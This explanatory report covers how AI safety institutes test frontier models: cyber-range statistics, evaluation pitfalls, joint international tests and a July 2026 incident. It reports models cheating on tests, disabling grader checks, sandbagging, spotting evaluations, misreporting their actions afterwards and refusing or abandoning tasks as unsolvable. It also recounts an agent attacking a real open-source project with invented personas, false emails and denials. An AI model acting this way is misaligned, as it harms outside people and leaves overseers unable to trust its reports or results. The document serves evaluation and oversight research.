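For 6 successes in 10, the centre is 0.572 and the half-width is 0.260, so the interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If the model still succeeded in 60% of attempts, 40 attempts would narrow the interval to between 45% and 74%, and 100 attempts to between 50% and 69%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many attempts, which soon becomes expensive on a range. AISI has released a tool called optstop that repeats tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise enough.

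The Wilson method is also useful when a model never succeeds. For 0 successes in 10, the simplest textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could not succeed, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

However, the interval covers only chance variation between attempts at one task under one set of conditions. A hundred attempts at The Last Ones would show precisely how a model does on that task but very little about how it would do on another network. For a suite of tasks, AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. This treats each task as one observation, so adding new tasks usually reduces the uncertainty more than making more attempts at existing ones.

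Testers also have to decide whether to measure the average success rate, which is the chance that a single attempt works, or the chance that at least one of several attempts works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 60% average rate would succeed at least once in three attempts about 94% of the time. A model with a 10% rate would have about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

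An attacker who can retry freely will care mostly about getting in once, but the average success rate is more relevant if a failed attempt alerts the victim. To filter out lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would pass that test about 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success were enough.

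The formula does not apply to the average for a whole suite. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. If it instead had a 50% chance of solving each task, it would solve nearly all of them within ten attempts. Real models are somewhere in between. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. The share of problems solved rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, partly because each attempt had a tenth of the tokens and partly because some problems remained out of reach. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share rose from 42% to 61%.

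### What the 2026 cyber tests found

These are the main results on The Last Ones. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals for the rate of complete takeovers.

| Model | Complete takeovers | Interval | Average steps, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 |
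| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | – |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 17 |

The table gives stronger evidence that a takeover is possible than it does about how the models rank. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, and failures in other runs don't change that. But the difference between 6 and 3 successes is weak evidence that the newer Mythos version was better than the first version or GPT-5.5. Two models that both had a true success rate of 45% would finish at least three successes apart in about a quarter of such comparisons.

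The newer Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The first version had failed there, though AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the office part of the network and never properly reached the industrial part. The first version succeeded 73% of the time on narrow, expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI received both versions of Mythos Preview under the same product name, so a report on a model has to specify the version. It should also describe the agent's tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and the uncertainty in the results. The joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024 (US AISI, 2024), had sections on most of these points. Companies also publish institutes' results. OpenAI, for example, included both governments' cyber tests in its own safety document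 on GPT-5.5. But AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot fully repeat its work.

The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before anyone could download its weights. Moonshot has since published them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. British and American testers had time for only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Besides the range, they used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cyber. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The most capable models did so for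 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, also far below the best American models' 28.5. Its single takeover still matters because anyone who downloads the weights can try more than once. By August, four closed models had also completed the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.

The joint assessment also combines scores from several benchmarks on one scale, taking into account how hard each task is. A gain of 400 points means ten times higher odds of solving a task, so a 10% chance would rise to about 53%. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

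### How far open-weight models trail

AISI measures the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. These comparisons give the headline gap of four to seven months.

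The range result is weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also matches the narrow-task gap less closely for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study. That model trailed by five months on narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from either model, so the true gaps may be slightly smaller.

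The closed models in these comparisons also came out before the large improvements of April 2026, so the study could not show how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, released five months after Opus 4.6 and three months after the first Mythos version, is an early data point. Its average on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6 but well below that of even the first Mythos version.

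Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.6. An attacker can spend some of that saving on more attempts, but a cheap model is useless if it never succeeds. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. For example, ten $85 runs with three successes would cost about $283 per success.

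### Task length and the pace of progress

To compare models over several years, AISI estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate. Length means the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may be much faster. In its simplest form, the method fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is e^(a/b), and the 80% horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b), which is always shorter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so two reports can give very different horizons for the same model because they use different success rates. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, AISI put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

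In the December 2025 Trends Report, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly a sixfold increase in a year. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. METR's results for software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration.

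AISI could not measure Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 very well either. Even with only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the suite could not show where these models would begin to fail.

Some of the apparent speed of progress comes from the token budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The larger budget also raises the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure warrants some caution because it is longer than any task AISI described in the suite, but the increase still shows that a small budget can badly understate a model's ability.

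Later tests also made the Trends Report's account of what agents could do out of date. The best models in late 2025 completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, and they usually managed only the easiest of the first three stages of a nine-stage range. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack. The ranges were different, and AISI said in the Trends Report that it had not used the largest possible budgets, so part of the jump may come from better testing. But Mythos Preview also beat older models under the same conditions, so testing cannot explain all of the jump.

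### Biology, chemistry and autonomy

Testers cannot ask a model to make a pathogen, so they test it on parts of the work. AISI has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts on biology in relative terms, which works out to a score of about 61%.

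AISI also asks models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Other AI models grade the protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. AISI checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

The most informative studies compare people who have a model with people who do not. In one, AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher for people who used frontier models than for people who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The difference in success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds may suggest. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the rate in the other group would be about 54%, not 94%. The study also tested only written plans,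 and carrying one out still takes skill, materials and equipment.

To assess autonomy, testers measure how much a model can do without human direction. The best models almost never completed hour-long software tasks in late 2023 but did so over 40% of the time by mid-2025. AISI also tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. On 11 simplified tasks, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on other computers and staying there. A real attempt would require all of these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. As with the cyber results, these older figures probably understate what current models can do. In a more recent test by Epoch AI, a research group, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made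 progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### Why a capability score is not an estimate of harm

On The Last Ones, the agent starts inside a network deliberately built with a path to the target. Nobody is defending the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. A 60% success rate on this range therefore does not mean that 60% of attacks on companies would succeed. AISI concluded from the first Mythos results that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

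Harm also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model and bypass its guardrails, and what they could have done without it. Suppose a model helps a criminal gang break into 55 poorly defended companies a year instead of 50, adding five break-ins. If the same model let a hundred amateurs do what only the gang could do before, it would add far more, but its score on the range would be the same.

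Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI's engineers used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of the institute's own research platform. One model, using under £150 in tokens, found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. AISI says a routine review would probably have missed it. The finding led to a repair, and it is evidence that the skills from the ranges carry over to a real system.

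Evidence from outside the institutes is mixed. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

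A test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because a skilled attacker might guide the agent past the point where it gets stuck, build a better scaffold or spend more. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it. AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack, which should better show how models would perform against well-protected networks.

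## Why test results can mislead and how institutes check one another

A model's score reflects its ability only if the tasks work, the grader is right and the model doesn't cheat or deliberately underperform. Otherwise the score can be too low or too high, even if testers repeat the test many times. Institutes look for such errors in the records of their own tests, and since 2024 they have also worked together to test some models.

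| Source of error | Usual effect | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little elicitation | Ability looks too low | Improve prompts, tools and budgets; look for refusals |
| Prompts tuned on the test questions | Ability looks too high | Use separate questions for tuning |
| Answers seen in training or found online | Ability looks too high | Keep questions private; cut internet access |
| Faulty task | Too low if nobody could solve it, too high if it has a shortcut | Small trial runs; reading the records |
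| Unreliable automatic grader | Either way | Compare with human grades on a sample |
| Cheating | Ability looks too high if the cheat works | Search the records for forbidden actions |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ability looks too low | Compare results on easier and harder tasks |
| Recognising a test | The model often looks safer than it is | Remove cues; report signs of recognition |

### Low effort, leaked answers and faulty tasks

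UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports behaviour that success rates alone would not have shown. The institute checked 6,390 test records from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cyber tasks ten times. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said in effect that nobody could solve the task with the information provided.

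A score will also be too high if testers adjust their prompts until a model does well on a set of questions and then report its score on the same questions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests trying out ideas by hand on two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the settings are final.

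Leaked answers also raise scores. A model may have seen them in training, or an agent may look them up during the test. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI found that two OpenAI models had used online solutions, GPT-5 in three cases and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix old bugs in real software, some agents looked up later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Unlike a web search, which testers can see in the record of a run, a memorised answer may leave no trace. The best protection is therefore to keep the questions private, although this prevents outside checks.

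Some test tasks contain errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt in a test of harmful requests that treated the use of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyright violation. Canada's institute was grading the answers in a Canadian context, and the copyright had expired there in 2016. A model that helped could have looked unsafe for doing something lawful.

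The same model can also perform differently depending on who hosts it. A provider may compress it to save money, limit how much text it can read at once or make a mistake in the set-up. NAAIMES recommends comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is a sensible way to find faults, but a tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until the results match the developer's is no longer checking them independently.

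### Cheating

In July 2026 the UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of models that break the rules of its cyber tests. The study defines cheating as an action that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly forbidden, and that the model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut the task should not allow. The model need not intend to deceive. The tests involve hacking, but each task has rules about what the model may attack.

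Another AI model read the full record of each run and flagged cheating. The institute refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and measured how many known cases it missed. The monitor can still miss some cheating, so the rates are lower limits. All five models tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

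The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the testing software for answers. A set-up mistake made one model's task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI admits it could have worked on less secure systems.

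When asked afterwards, the models did not always acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning text in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it writes any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

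These rates cover attempts to cheat and don't show how much cheating raises scores. The institute did not publish scores with and without the cheated runs. It says that its staff read transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated the results.

Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for CAISI, the American centre, searched its old test records and found that a model had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by using newer code and 0.2% by disabling checks in the automatic grader. On an internal cyber benchmark, models succeeded in 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Counting those runs as failures would lower the average success rate by at least 4.8 percentage points.

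The British and American rates are not comparable. CAISI counted only successes, and its definition covers any solution that defeats the purpose of the measurement, even if the model broke no explicit rule. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. The British study found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the difference between models to their training. But CAISI cites research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. Such impossible tasks probably produce much higher rates than ordinary ones. Five models from two companies are also too few to settle whether there is a trend.

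A small amount of cheating can make a measurement unreliable if it happens on the tasks that most affect the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left out the cheated runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

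None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so marking the run as a failure can understate its ability. Marking it as a success gives credit for a skill the test was not measuring, and excluding such runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

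### Hidden ability and models that recognise a test

A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would look the same as a weaker model's. A strange pattern of results, such as success on hard tasks and failure on much easier ones, is a reason to investigate but does not prove intent. In late 2025 UK AISI published an auditing game comparing ten detection methods. In such a game, testers try to identify models that are hiding an ability.

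Evaluation awareness is a related problem. A model may behave differently if something in the prompt or the computer system suggests it is being tested. If it becomes more careful, tests of its guardrails or honesty will make it look safer or more honest than it is. It can also become less careful. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets that it believed were simulated.

Removing every clue from a test environment is hard. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Even a small mistake can leave a clue. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark of harmful agent tasks whose error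 messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark".

Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how often they occur. But a model may recognise a test even when its reasoning contains no such remark, and NAAIMES describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research. A low count of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model behaved as it would in ordinary use.

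### How transcript analysis works

Many of these checks depend on transcripts, which record the instructions, the model's messages, the tools it used and what they returned. A transcript can be as long as a novel, and an evaluation can produce thousands. Britain's institute and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to search transcripts. A tester writes a "scanner", which either looks for particular words or uses another AI model to answer a question about the transcript.

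In one example, Dubois and colleagues, from the British and American institutes, METR and elsewhere, ran agents on Cybench and got surprisingly low scores. They read some of the failed runs and found that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few more cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.

The researchers then wrote a scanner that used an AI model to sort each transcript into one of four groups: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and a persistent refusal. At first the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of judging the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer. They compared its labels with ones a researcher had assigned by hand, and 99% matched. The comparison also showed that some agents abandoned a task and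 called it unsolvable, so the researchers added this behaviour to the definition of avoidance.

That 99% applies to refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise. Cheating is harder to judge because the scanner needs the rules and the intended solution. AI graders can also be biased towards longer answers, and sometimes towards text from themselves or similar models. CAISI gives its AI reviewers the intended solution where there is one, asks each for a confidence from 1 to 10, and counted a detection in its cheating figures only if the average confidence was at least 5. Using several reviewers helps less if they all make the same mistakes.

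In October 2026 Britain's institute released another free tool, Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should release the transcripts of their own tests by default, restricting access where needed. Outsiders could then look for refusals, faults and cheating without running the model again.

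### The International Network's joint tests

Institutes can also check one another's results by testing the same model. The International Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, and two larger ones in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later joint tests by the Network. Pairs of members have continued to work together, as Britain and the United States did on Kimi K3.

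The February 2025 exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran all the language tests, and each institute then had people grade the answers in the languages it knew. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that a separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity, with over 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks.

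On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model was which. Results in other languages were usually somewhat worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. Guardrails against jailbreaking were the weakest.

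The choice of grader mattered about as much as the language. An AI model also graded every answer, and it disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreements most often arose when the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer as factual, while the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

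So an institute that relied on the AI grader alone would have overstated the models' safety. It also could not have told whether a gap between Japanese and English came from the guardrails or from the grader. Human grades are not perfect either. Most languages had only a few graders, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

The settings may have affected the results too. In the jailbreaking test, Singapore put the developer's instructions and the user's text in a single message, which made it less clear which instructions the model should follow. The reported results also come from one run per language, although Vij and colleagues found repeated runs in English and Japanese consistent enough. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, using the same settings but a slightly different technical set-up, to see how much the set-up mattered.

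The July 2025 exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) says that the aim was to find problems with the methods, not to rank models. In Singapore's part, two models acted as agents in nine languages, and two others graded them. People then graded the agents too, but they could see the AI grades, which may have made the human and AI graders agree more than they would have independently. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

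Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed with a joint test of how agents leak data in ordinary use, without an attacker. An agent might send confidential figures to the wrong audience because it fails to recognize that they are sensitive. People can reasonably disagree about such cases, so some differences between human and automatic grades may come from an unclear standard rather than a bad grader.

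### What the Network agreed in 2026

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and adopted the Network's current name, with Britain as coordinator. Their conclusions appeared in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should state the purpose of an evaluation in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report uncertainty, check the quality of results even when money is short, and consider different languages and cultures. These are basic rules of good measurement that few would dispute. CAISI (2026) called the result a "preliminary consensus" and said it would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network.

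The members did not settle whether every test should start from a specific account of how harm could occur, what to prioritise when resources are limited, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

The Network had finished its best-practice guide by the time it met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide covers existing automatically graded tests, such as sets of questions. It leaves out agents, guardrails, the interpretation of results, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful. The Network has therefore not yet agreed on practices for some of its members' most important work, including the cyber ranges. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

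Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, while withholding details that could help someone make a weapon or defeat a guardrail. France recommended starting with light tests and going deeper if they find something. That would save money, but light tests may miss some abilities, since some in the British cyber results appeared only with very large computing budgets.

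### Whether several institutes provide independent confirmation

A result is more likely to be right if two institutes reach it, but how much more likely depends on whether they could have made the same mistake. Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are unrelated, two institutes will both miss it 1% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.1% of the time. But if half of each institute's misses come from a fault in a task they all use, two institutes will both miss it about 5% of the time, and adding a third barely lowers that figure.

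The institutes share testing tools. Both the British institute and the American centre use Inspect, and the Network's guide recommends it and Moonshot, which Singapore used in the joint tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says the American centre helped shape the design of Inspect Scout. More people look for bugs in shared software, but if a shared tool or task contains a scoring error, repeating the test with it will reproduce the error.

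The members also shared less of the work in the joint exercises than the membership list suggests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the one on agents. The United States did not take part in that exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three exercises.

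Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but the lead institute ran them and graded the results with its own tools. Kenya's staff could check the grader by spotting wrong answers in Kiswahili, but they had no documented way to repeat the test themselves. Lack of money does not fully explain this, since Canada is a rich country and had a similar role. The published records do not show whether either institute wanted to run models.

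Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint test have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test and be free to publish its findings. This would make joint tests more independent, though the institutes could still use the same faulty tasks. Agreement between different kinds of test is better evidence. For example, METR's software tasks and the British institute's cyber tasks gave similar estimates of how fast AI agents were improving, and a faulty task in one set could not have affected the other.

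The institutes also depend on the same few companies for access to closed models, and sometimes on the American government's consent. Access can come with limits on publication. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A second tester under the same agreement would face the same restriction. With open-weight models, an institute can choose its own tasks and publish its findings without the developer's permission. The institutes can therefore check one another most freely on open-weight models, which are some months behind the frontier.

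## The UK institute's incident of July 2026 and the containment of tests

If a model acts outside a test while its guardrails are off, the testers may cause the kind of harm they are trying to prevent. Agents acted this way during a cyber test at the British institute, AISI, from 25 to 28 July 2026, taking 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

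### What the agents did

The test was the exercise mentioned earlier that compared an old cyber range with a new one. Agents went beyond the task in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and accounted for 17 of the actions. The other run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and accounted for the remaining two.

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its 43 runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. That interval assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not, because some agents used what others had left behind. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused GitHub login tokens that another agent had left behind, according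 to OpenAI's account of recent incidents at AISI and the private testing company Irregular, quoted by CyberScoop.

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others will install. The agent found an open-source project on GitHub that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, proposed a harmful change to the code, and invented people to vouch for the change. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names and tried to trick AI coding tools into running its code. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to support the denial. A human maintainer rejected the change.

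A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), shows that this sequence lasted about 34 hours. It also shows that a suspicious outsider tried the code in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly had access to that environment. The lack of harm was therefore partly due to outsiders' caution. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases.

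### An open door

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. No agent escaped or tried to escape from the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and none tried to attack AISI's own systems.

Other testers had different failures that summer. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected to the internet by accident.

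However, "no escape" is only modestly reassuring. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a sandbox as a way to limit a model's access to external systems. In July the sandbox protected AISI's computers but did not block access to anyone else's. Willison was surprised to find no network sandboxing and thought that, with the filters also off, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the gap was in the cyber ranges, where a model had the most reason to attack something.

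AISI also stresses that the public cannot use these models in the configurations it tested. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that the invited organisations also use it without Fable 5's classifiers, so they may be using something fairly close to what AISI tested.

### The response

- 25 July: the unsanctioned actions began.
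- 28 July, morning: AISI's security monitoring noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began to review the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub.
- Within an hour of the alert: AISI declared an incident, ended all the runs, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to its most capable models.
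- The following hours and days: staff reviewed all 122 runs, using automated searches and expert reading.
- Before publication: AISI told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI also contacted other affected people and organisations, and informed the National Cyber Security Centre.
- 4 August: AISI published its report. It also paused its riskiest tests.
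- 1 October: AISI described its security changes in an update. By then it had resumed the paused tests.

The response was quick once it started, but the hour is measured from the alert, which came three days after the unsanctioned actions began. General security monitoring raised the alert after detecting unusual traffic. If the agent had not used Tor, it might have continued for longer.

AISI has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Anthropic ran a similar search of about 141,000 transcripts after its own incidents and reported three cases. But the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, as the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains.

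### Which causes mattered

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent kept looking for a way to complete its task. Nobody told it to deceive people. AISI also lists several contributing conditions, and its later experiments give some idea of how much they mattered.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, which fits earlier research on impossible benchmarks. But correcting the prompts would not have prevented every violation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

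Missing instructions may have mattered more. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction in simulated challenges by adding one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it.

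The figures cannot be applied directly to the July incident, because the researchers tested a different model and used the ten scenarios that had provoked it most often in early tests. But if one sentence prevents most attacks, its absence was probably an important cause of the incident. Four attacks still occurred with the sentence in place, so testers should not rely on instructions alone.

The lack of live monitoring allowed the behaviour to continue but did not cause it. Martin calls this the failure that all the incidents had in common: "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but he also thinks monitoring designed for the test should have been running from the start.

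AISI says that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. It had some warning. On 21 July, it published its study of cheating, in which models had attacked systems other than their targets, and OpenAI disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared to its own. The unsanctioned actions at AISI began four days later.

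### Did Mythos 5 think its targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether the model could reasonably have thought so. The researchers recreated the situation without an internet connection and varied what the model knew.

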